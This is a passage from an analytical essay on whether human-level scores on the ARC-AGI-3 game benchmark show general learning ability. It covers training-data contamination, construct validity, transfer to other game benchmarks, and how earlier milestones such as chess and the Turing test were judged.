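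- **A task its developers did not prepare it for.** Chollet calls success here "developer-aware generalization", because it takes into account what the developers knew as well as what the system saw.

Chollet's definition needs the last of these, because developers who know what sort of test is coming can buy skill at it beforehand.

A new game can easily be the same kind of game as older ones. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the cutoff date for the model's training data, but it is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years.

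### How well the safeguards work

ARC Prize's hidden sets are a good defence against memorising particular games. Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize has never published, so remembered solutions to the 25 public ones can't explain the result.

The semi-private games could still leak, because every frame and move passes through the company's servers during a test. The games are deterministic, so a company that recorded a winning run could train a later model to repeat it. The risk grows with use because ARC Prize tests every model on the same 55 games, and a company whose model wins nearly all of them could record a winning run for each game it wins. Training on those records would be cheating, and nothing in ARC Prize's account of Astra suggests that it happened. Switching to the fully private games wouldn't remove the risk, since testing a commercial model on them would expose them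 in the same way.

It is much harder to make sure that the *kind* of game is new. ARC Prize tries to do this by using mechanics in the hidden games that the public ones lack, and by checking that no single program that solves two games is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

This check is weaker than it sounds because by itself it mainly catches near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest programs that win two games are 400 lines each, or 800 in total. The check flags the pair only if one program of 400 lines or fewer wins both. That program can't be shorter than 400 lines, since it also wins each game separately, so the check flags the pair only if the second game requires nothing beyond the first. Two games that share half their code need 600 lines between them and pass. In practice nobody finds the shortest possible programs, so the check may sometimes catch more than this. The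 designers also review each other's ideas before building anything.

It also compares the games only with one another. ARC Prize tells its designers that their games shouldn't resemble existing video games either, but it can't compare its games with ones that a company has generated privately for training.

### Training on lookalikes

*ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of over-preparing a system. Task-specific overfitting means building or training the system with knowledge of certain games and then testing it on those games. The program that replays human moves is an extreme example. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either with a purpose-built harness or by training it on many imitations of them.

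Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting. ARC Prize describes how a laboratory could produce enough imitations of its older puzzles:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the benchmark.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the cycle starts again.

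ARC Prize thinks this could scale to millions of puzzles, so many that a "new" puzzle would always be close to one the model had practised. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) have already automated the first step. Their generator, described in *ConceptARC at Scale*, makes puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. When they checked 1,600 of these puzzles by hand, only 6.2% were inconsistent or ambiguous.

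The same loop should work for games. A game can detect a win automatically, and the number of moves measures how good the win was. ARC Prize has also published its design rules, which a laboratory could follow to build similar games. Making the games varied would be the hard part, since ARC Prize's own designers often found it harder to think of a game than to program one.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose designers build each game from four of 100 possible mechanics, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. A model trained on a million randomly generated games would have seen fewer than a quarter of them, so most test games would be new combinations. But it would have practised each pair of mechanics about 1,200 times and each set of three about 25 times. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to be difficult because of how its mechanics combine, and this model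 would have seen most of each combination before. It would be unprepared only for mechanics missing from its training games.

Practice on imitations doesn't guarantee a high score. Mondorf and colleagues trained two specialised models from scratch on puzzles from their generator, and these solved 17.6% and 7.4% of the test items. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5%. But a laboratory would more likely train an already capable large model on the imitations, and this comparison doesn't show how much that would help.

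ARC Prize says its official leaderboard focuses on systems that are offered through a general-purpose interface and not specially prepared for the benchmark. It can exclude specially prepared harnesses because it chooses which harness to run, but it can't exclude special training, because it can't tell from the interface what a company trained its model on.

### Evidence from the older puzzles

Companies have already trained models on the earlier ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported training on the public training puzzles, and a correction added that Anthropic had also trained on the public test puzzles. Anthropic said it had not trained on the semi-private puzzles, which produced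 the scores it reported.

Neither company was necessarily doing anything wrong, since ARC Prize released the training puzzles so that systems could learn the format and the core knowledge involved. But this kind of task is no longer new to models trained on hundreds of these puzzles.

For Google, the evidence is an inference by ARC Prize, not a disclosure by the company. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt presented each grid as an array of digits and didn't mention ARC or say which colour each digit stands for, yet the model used the benchmark's colour code correctly.

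This is strong evidence that Gemini had been exposed to ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. The puzzles had been public since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from papers and discussions, without training on millions of imitation puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that a new form of overfitting is occurring on the older benchmarks. They say they can't tell whether it is deliberate or measure how much it raises scores.

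### Right answers from unintended rules

A system may solve even a new puzzle without finding the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, investigated how often this happens. Their co-author Melanie Mitchell also sits on the panel that reviews ARC Prize's scoring method.

Researchers used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 simple ARC-style tasks built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Three models had to give both the answer and the rule they had found. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

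One task requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Colour numbers are arbitrary, so this rule fitted every example only by coincidence. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colour numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right.

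| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models in this comparison received the grids as text and could run Python code, while people saw pictures.

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but its correct answers were much more likely to rest on an unintended or incorrect rule. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true human share could well be above the measured 7%.

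An unintended rule works only on new tasks that share the same coincidence, so success on familiar-looking puzzles is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are probably less vulnerable to this. Each game has at least six levels, whereas a static puzzle requires a single answer, so a player with a wrong rule starts wasting moves as soon as the rule fails on a level. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may rely on such rules less often.

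### Changing the puzzles

Changing something that shouldn't matter can show how much a system depends on familiarity. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with punctuation marks and other symbols, kept the logic the same, and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

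The researchers attribute this to overfitting from training on ARC tasks. But language models may handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation, whether or not they have seen ARC. Either way, the model kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1 after the change, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success there.

A tougher approach is to write new puzzles and ask for more than the answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on whether they could use a rule in five ways:

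- write a program that carries it out
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models managed all five for between 21% and 58% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but for between 1% and 8% of the 50 puzzles the team made by hand.

The researchers also judged the new puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the effect of novelty on this drop can't be separated from the effect of difficulty. The human check was informal. Two or three team members tried each puzzle in its ordinary form, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one succeeded. People might also do worse if they had to use each rule in all five ways.

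The researchers also took 20 public puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it ten new variations of each. It failed at least one variation on 15 of the 20. The puzzles were as familiar as before, so the failures show that passing a puzzle's tests once can overstate how reliably a model grasps the rule.

An examiner could apply the same idea to games, for example by keeping the appearance of r11l but making the disc sit a third of the way from one diamond to the other instead of halfway. A player relying on a remembered midpoint rule would keep missing the ring, while one that learned from the screen would lose only a few moves. Results on static puzzles can't replace this test, because a player in a game can discover a changed rule by acting.

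### What is known about training on games

OpenAI's July post explains how memory settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't say whether the company had trained it on ARC-AGI-3 or similar games. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss training data either. Anthropic's correction concerns ARC-AGI-1 and came out before ARC-AGI-3 was released, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic prepared its models for this kind of game.

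We can't tell from the scores whether the tasks are still new to these systems. Scores rose from below 1% to near 100% in the six months after ARC Prize released the benchmark. Laboratories training on imitations of the tasks could explain this rise, but so could models getting better at long tasks in general, and better memory certainly accounts for part of it. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 do about equally well on ARC-AGI-1, but there is a large gap between them on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because only one of the companies trained its model on games, or because one model is better at learning by acting.

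Experience with other games doesn't always help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking an ARC-AGI-3 game for a different game among the models' common failures. Both models scored below 1%, so any games in their training data hadn't prepared them for these.

Uncertainty about a model's training weakens the evidence from a high score much more than the evidence from a low one. If a laboratory had secretly trained a model on thousands of imitations of the tasks and it still scored below 1%, that would be even stronger evidence that it couldn't learn as people do. If a model scored 99.9% after the same training, the score would be much weaker evidence of human-like learning, because much of the learning might have taken place before the test.

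### People have played games too

The human participants also had experience with similar tasks. They had played other games over the years, and they got more practice in ARC Prize's own sessions. Based on its totals, about five in six recorded attempts came from someone who had already tried at least one other candidate game. The human baseline therefore mostly describes people playing a new game of a familiar kind. If "new" meant free of any related experience, the human results wouldn't count as performance on new tasks either.

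That doesn't justify deliberately preparing a model for the test, though. Nobody prepared the human participants for ARC-AGI-3, so when they do well, it shows that ordinary experience carries over to an unfamiliar test, which is the ability Chollet wants to measure. At the testing centre they practised on a handful of games in 90 minutes, while a laboratory could give a model millions.

A student who has spent a year on imitations of an exam may get the same mark as one who took a general course. Both marks are accurate, but the coached student's is a worse guide to how they would do in a different exam. Similarly, a model trained on a million imitations of a test's games may really be able to learn another game of that sort in as few moves as a person. That ability is impressive, and training on sufficiently varied games might even produce a good general learner. Checking whether it did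 would require testing the model on tasks that don't resemble those games.

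## Does success on these games show ability beyond them?

Even if a system with no special training played all 55 hidden games, each new to it, as efficiently as people do, a sceptic could still say that it had only shown skill at small grid games. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection to earlier tests, and its argument applies to any benchmark that claims to measure a general ability.

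Raji and colleagues take their title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. They think a "general" benchmark is like this museum. It contains a finite set of tasks that somebody chose at a certain time for certain reasons, and success shows ability at those tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the set is still finite.

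Raji and colleagues give the example of GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that researchers treated as a test of language understanding. Its designers informally surveyed colleagues for suggestions, then narrowed the list partly by licensing and file format. Doing well on every GLUE task is not the same as understanding language. Raji and colleagues would expect the designers of a real test of a general ability to choose tasks systematically, based on a theory of that ability.

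ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this criticism because ARC Prize started from a theory. But the theory mainly determines what knowledge a game may require. It doesn't specify which kinds of learning a set of games must include to represent everything people can learn, and the milestone depends on that.

### Construct validity

Intelligence is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about such a quality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Of these, 78% came with a definition of what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% came with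 any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 32% included a comparison with people.

ARC-AGI-3 does better than many of these benchmarks because it has an explicit definition and an extensive human baseline. Its weakness is that its tasks are narrower than the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In ARC-AGI-3, the phenomenon is how efficiently a system learns anything a person can learn, the task is to win 55 games, and the metric is a count of moves.

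Whether success on these games shows ability beyond them depends mostly on two kinds of validity. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability being measured. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts how a system will do outside the games.

Statistics can get us from the 55 games to others like them. A system with a score of 100%, such as GPT-6.2, has finished every game. If the games were a random sample of those that ARC Prize's studio might make, we could be 95% confident that the system would finish at least

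$$0.05^{1/55} \approx 0.947$$

or about 95%, of all such games. But the calculation doesn't apply to anything the studio would never make, such as a course in Portuguese.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize acknowledged that the games cover only a limited range when it declined to call Astra an AGI. The main omissions are these:

- Language, numbers and cultural symbols are missing on purpose, because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning and not acquired knowledge.
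- Physical action is also missing on purpose. The games wait for the player to move, so that they test reasoning instead of reflexes.
- Chance plays no part. This has a practical benefit, because ARC Prize can replay a recorded game exactly and check that nothing has broken.
- Some games have objects that act with a purpose, like the guards in tu93, but there is nobody to persuade, teach or bargain with. The ban on language rules most of this out.
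- Every goal has an end. A level is over when the player reaches a fixed winning state, which makes automatic scoring possible.
- Nothing the player learns has to last for long. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a target of about 20 minutes per game, which suits 90-minute testing sessions, and no game requires anything learned in another.

A test that leaves out a skill for a good reason still doesn't measure that skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's result on that exam doesn't predict how it would handle large numbers, where language models struggle. Similarly, banning language makes ARC-AGI-3 fairer, but the score can't show whether a system learns well from a teacher or a textbook, which is how people acquire most of their complicated skills.

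The lack of language is probably the least serious of these gaps for today's leading systems, because they are language models and plenty of other evidence shows how they handle text. The lack of chance is more serious. In a deterministic game, one click can prove what a button does, but a doctor who firmly concluded that a treatment worked after one patient recovered would often be wrong. Learning in an uncertain world requires judging how much evidence is enough, and a system could play all 135 games perfectly without this ability.

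Open-ended goals and long-term learning matter just as much to the definition, because many human skills take years to learn and have no winning state. ARC Prize says it is considering how future benchmarks might test open-ended innovation.

ARC-AGI-3 scores may also depend partly on how well a model reads grids, which the test shouldn't measure. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. They argue that part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is visual and that the underlying rules are fairly simple. If they are right, some of the rise in scores since March may come from models getting better at reading grids.

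ARC Prize had drawn the opposite conclusion after a model using the Duke harness played tr87 well from the ordinary frames. Neither result settles the question. Battleday and colleagues also let Gemini keep its hidden reasoning between moves, which the official harness didn't do at launch, so the text format may not fully explain its performance. Games that are easy to rewrite as text may also be easier in other ways.

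### The case for a narrow test

Defenders of the benchmark can accept all these gaps but still argue that a narrow test can detect a general ability, just as a thermometer under the tongue can detect a fever that affects the whole body.

Their best example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 test in which people pick the missing pattern in a grid. The puzzles involve no language, other people or long-term projects, yet people who do well on them tend to do well on many other mental tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* names Raven's test as one of the inspirations for the ARC puzzles. The paper also explains why the ARC puzzles have such sparse content. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the ability to apply what one has already learned. A test of fluid intelligence needs to leave out facts and vocabulary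 because they would make it partly a test of crystallized intelligence.

This is a serious reply, and it means a list of missing subjects can't refute the milestone by itself. But a thermometer works because blood carries heat around the body. Similarly, the reply succeeds only if something in a machine links its skill at the games to its other abilities, and there are three reasons to doubt that.

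The findings about matrix puzzles concern differences between people. Someone with a very low score can still hold a conversation, recognise friends, cook and learn a new job. We know this from everyday experience rather than from the test, which only ranks people who already have general intelligence. A machine with a top score might have none of the abilities we take for granted in people.

Developers can also build one ability without the others that usually come with it in people. A program called the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Another, CompressARC, scored between 20% and 34% with 76,000. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. We could safely assume that a person who solved 45% of these puzzles could also read a newspaper or learn the rules of a card game, but neither program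 can do anything of the kind.

The third reason comes from ARC Prize itself. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models at the time reasoned well only in fields they knew a lot about, and called this strange because human reasoning isn't limited in that way. Newer models may be different. A matrix test is informative about people because they can use the same reasoning on unfamiliar subjects. If machines can't, a high score mainly shows that they reason well about problems like those on the test.

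The tiny programs are only a partial answer to the defenders, because every system that scores above 90% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is a general-purpose model that can also write code and discuss history. It would be surprising if these models' skill at the games were unrelated to their other abilities. Finding out how closely they are linked requires testing the same systems on other tasks.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

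*ARC-AGI-3* defends the older benchmarks' predictive record by arguing that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 reflected the advances that made AI coding tools useful. This is encouraging, but ARC Prize selected these two episodes afterwards. The benchmarks have been worse at predicting results on one another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3.

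A more systematic approach is to look for patterns in the scores of many systems. If two tests measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together, which researchers call convergent validity. They should also agree less closely with tests of *different* abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest way to formalise this is a latent factor model:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \, \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

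Here *x* is the score of system *i* on test *j*, measured from the average, and η is the system's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly. The number λ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or skill with that format. Factor analysis estimates these quantities from a table of scores. Bean and colleagues mention that researchers are still exploring its use for language models.

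ARC Prize's results page lists 19 models or model families with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. So for someone who only wants to know which models are better, ARC-AGI-3 adds little to ARC-AGI-2.

The sizes of the gaps are another matter:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
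|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

All nine models that scored below 82% on ARC-AGI-2 scored about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Models above that level scored anywhere from 8% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This would make sense if the games required the ability to find the rule in a static puzzle, but also required much more.

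Differences in harness probably explain some of this, but not all. Even with the same Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, while their model families are only 2.5 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 therefore adds information, at least about models that have nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2.

The high rank correlation is also weaker evidence of a shared ability than it looks, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so their scores on two unrelated tests would often rise together. Both tests also come from the same foundation. A factor analysis would be more informative if it included very different tests and compared models of similar size and age.

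Strong performance elsewhere doesn't guarantee a high score on the games. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, even though OpenAI said it had done part of a smaller model's training by itself. The model was excellent at code and mathematics but seemed unable to figure out games that he could work out in a few minutes.

Sol was more capable on the games than this suggests. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schema* that it scored 62.3% on the public games in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 96.7% with their own harness. In any case, Sol's results show only that a system can be good at programming while scoring badly on the games. Testing the milestone requires knowing whether systems that score *well* on the games are also good at other things.

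### The same systems on other games

The closest independent test is DiG-bench, a set of 70 handmade games from Battleday and colleagues. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player isn't told the rules or the goal. But the screen is a short string of text, usually a single line, and the rules are stranger. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many of the games have a sandbox where the player can experiment freely, and players are scored on whether they win, not on how many steps they take.

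At least one person won each game on the first attempt, but this doesn't show that a typical person would win. The players included members of puzzle-solving communities, and some games took them more than an hour.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when given the rules in plain language, which is good evidence that discovering the rules is the hard part. On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. This matches what ARC Prize found in its own games, so the finding on efficiency seems to hold beyond coloured grids, at least for levels that a model can beat.

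The ability to discover rules at all carries over less reliably. A harness called Prime Agent, running Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, close to the human baseline. Battleday and colleagues then tried it on the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench, another set of discovery games. It did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness, which won eight. But nobody has measured how many of those 20 games an average person would win, so Prime Agent may not have done worse than people there.

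GPT-6 Astra did better. Zeng and colleagues gave it the 21 public DiG-bench games, and with the basic harness it won 11, 16 or 19, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. They then used Schema, in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. With Schema, Astra won 19, 20 and 21 games at the same three reasoning settings.

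Astra's 19 wins out of 21 on DiG-bench with a basic harness are the best evidence so far that its ability extends beyond the format of ARC-AGI-3. But they don't show that it extends far, because the DiG-bench games are also short puzzles with hidden rules and a definite way to win.

MazeBench tests exploration over many hours, which both of those benchmarks leave out. It is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems, with lifts, springs and other mechanisms that the player must work out. The 50 best human players on its leaderboard had spent 37 hours on average and taken about 66,000 actions, and their median was 29 gems. In Codex, Astra had found 23 gems after about 20,700 actions. With Schema, it found 33 in about 27,800 actions over 36 hours.

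Astra therefore found about as many gems as very dedicated players, in fewer actions. Ordinary players would probably have found fewer. But these are partial scores, and even the Schema run found only a third of the gems.

Early in the run, Astra worked out that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had summarised and shortened Astra's history at least 20 times, Astra applied the rule to a new ice maze. It reached the gem in 38 moves, and every move turned out as predicted. Zeng and colleagues picked this example, and Astra kept the rule in a program file that Schema provided. Still, the episode shows a system reusing knowledge in a new place long after acquiring it, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests.

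In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) test the widest range of games. They argue that general intelligence should mean being able to learn any game that people make for one another. They used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, then played each version and told the model what to fix. The games require physical reasoning, social reasoning and planning, and many run in real time. Each of the 106 human participants played ten games, for two minutes per game. The AI models being tested received a description of each game, and the game paused every second while they chose their next moves.

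The best of seven models scored 8.5% of the human median, calculated as a geometric mean, which weights failures heavily. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 25% on the other 65 would have an ordinary average of 16.6% but a geometric mean of only 8.1%. The real models showed a similar split, with almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves.

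These models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but none of the systems that have since reached parity on ARC-AGI-3. The result therefore shows how large the gap was on ordinary commercial games shortly before ARC-AGI-3 came out, not that success on ARC-AGI-3 fails to carry over. Running Astra on the same 100 games would be an excellent test of the milestone, because their original designers wanted to entertain people and had no theory of intelligence in mind.

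The table keeps the tests that count whole games apart from those that give partial credit:

| Test | What the score counts | System | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-bench, all 70 games | Whole games won | Claude Opus 5 | 50 | At least one person won each |
| DiG-bench, 21 public games | Whole games won | GPT-6 Astra, basic harness | 19 | At least one person won each |
| DiG-bench, 21 public games | Whole games won | GPT-6 Astra, Schema | 21 | At least one person won each |
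| MazeBench | Gems found, out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 23 | 29 (median of the top 50) |
| MazeBench | Gems found, out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra, Schema | 33 | 29 (median of the top 50) |
| AI GameStore | Points, as a share of the human median | Best of seven older models | 8.5% | 100% |

Only the last row includes a comparison with typical players, and it is the only row with no system that has come close to parity on ARC-AGI-3. These results therefore don't yet show whether Astra learns a broad range of games as well as an ordinary person.

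### From games to work

Even a perfect record on games would leave most of the definition untested, since most of the skills people learn are not games. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much remote work AI can automate, which is much closer to what an employer would want to know. But the paper came out in October 2025, before any system had reached parity on ARC-AGI-3, so its original results can't show whether parity predicts success at work.

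A study could test whether success on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to other tasks by giving the same unfamiliar jobs to models that score about equally on older tests but far apart on ARC-AGI-3. If the models with high ARC-AGI-3 scores consistently learned the jobs faster, their scores would have predicted ability beyond the games. If both groups learned equally fast, the scores would mainly reflect skill at the games themselves.

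Such a study could also look for transfer more directly. Kim and Kim suggest changing a task's appearance while keeping the underlying relation the same, to test whether a system can reuse what it has learned. A system that had learned the midpoint rule in r11l, for example, might next have to place a depot halfway between two shops by moving the shops. If it had learned a general idea, it should need less trial and error than a system that had never played the game.

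The examiner would have to choose jobs that were new to every model in the study, because developers can train models to do familiar work well. ARC Prize invented its own games because of the same problem.

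## How were earlier AI milestones judged once machines reached them?

Until someone runs such a study, the best evidence of how much we can infer about other abilities from a test result comes from milestones that machines have already passed. Researchers said beforehand what it would mean for a machine to master chess, conversation, video games or the first ARC puzzles, and we can compare their expectations with what happened.

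AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting a feat as intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern they call the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". If ARC Prize refuses to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI only because of the AI effect, its refusal is no reason to doubt that Astra is one.

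But people who change their minds after a success may have a good reason. The success may have revealed that the task requires less than everyone thought. Two questions help to tell these situations apart:

1. Did the people who now play down the result say in advance what success would and wouldn't show? A caveat that came first can't be an excuse that someone made up afterwards.
2. Did the machine that succeeded also have the other abilities that people thought success would require? If it didn't, the task was a poor proxy for those abilities, and it makes sense to stop relying on it even if nobody saw the problem coming.

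Critics have moved the goalposts if they added a requirement only after a machine reached the milestone, and the machine did have the abilities that the milestone was expected to show. Someone who promised that a task would prove general intelligence and then found that it didn't was wrong about the task, but admitting the mistake isn't cheating.

### Chess

Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how to program a computer to play chess. Since people generally thought that skilful play required thinking, he foresaw that a good program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

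Newell, Shaw and Simon were more hopeful in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program looked for moves that served goals such as protecting the king or controlling the centre, roughly as a person might. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

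Hofstadter made the most specific prediction, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He doubted that a program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, a year after losing to him 4–2. "Human-level" here meant the best human player alive, under tournament conditions, a far higher standard than the median player in ARC-AGI-3. Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describe in *Deep Blue* (2002) how special-purpose chips examined more than 100 million positions per second and scored them using about 8,000 features. Grandmasters helped prepare the openings. None of this would have helped Deep Blue with tasks unrelated to chess.

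Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov in their first match. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play without deep thought, much as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, was disappointed for a different reason. Researchers had often compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study to learn about other organisms. In a 1997 review for *Science*, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

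Hofstadter fails on the first question, because he had predicted the opposite of what he later concluded. He passes on the second, because he had expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence and Deep Blue had none, so he was right to stop treating chess as evidence of it.

His original mistake was to assume that a machine would have to play chess the way people do. The same mistake is possible with any test whose difficulty is judged by how hard people find it.

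### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the person, and has to decide which is which. Turing thought the format could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include an addition, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. A machine that could handle that range would seem to need very broad abilities.

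In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Many people later treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass mark. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33% of the judges. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

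Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful version of the test with 284 people, some of them psychology students and the others recruited online. Each person played eight five-minute rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human witness and the machine at once on a split screen. The machine passed if interrogators did no better than guessing, meaning they picked it as the human at least half the time.

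Some of the language models got only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told what sort of person to play: young, introverted, familiar with internet culture and given to slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. These are the shares of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, as Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report them:

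| System | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Even without one, it would have met Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified it only 64% of the time. (The students did better, at 72%, so among them it would just have missed.)

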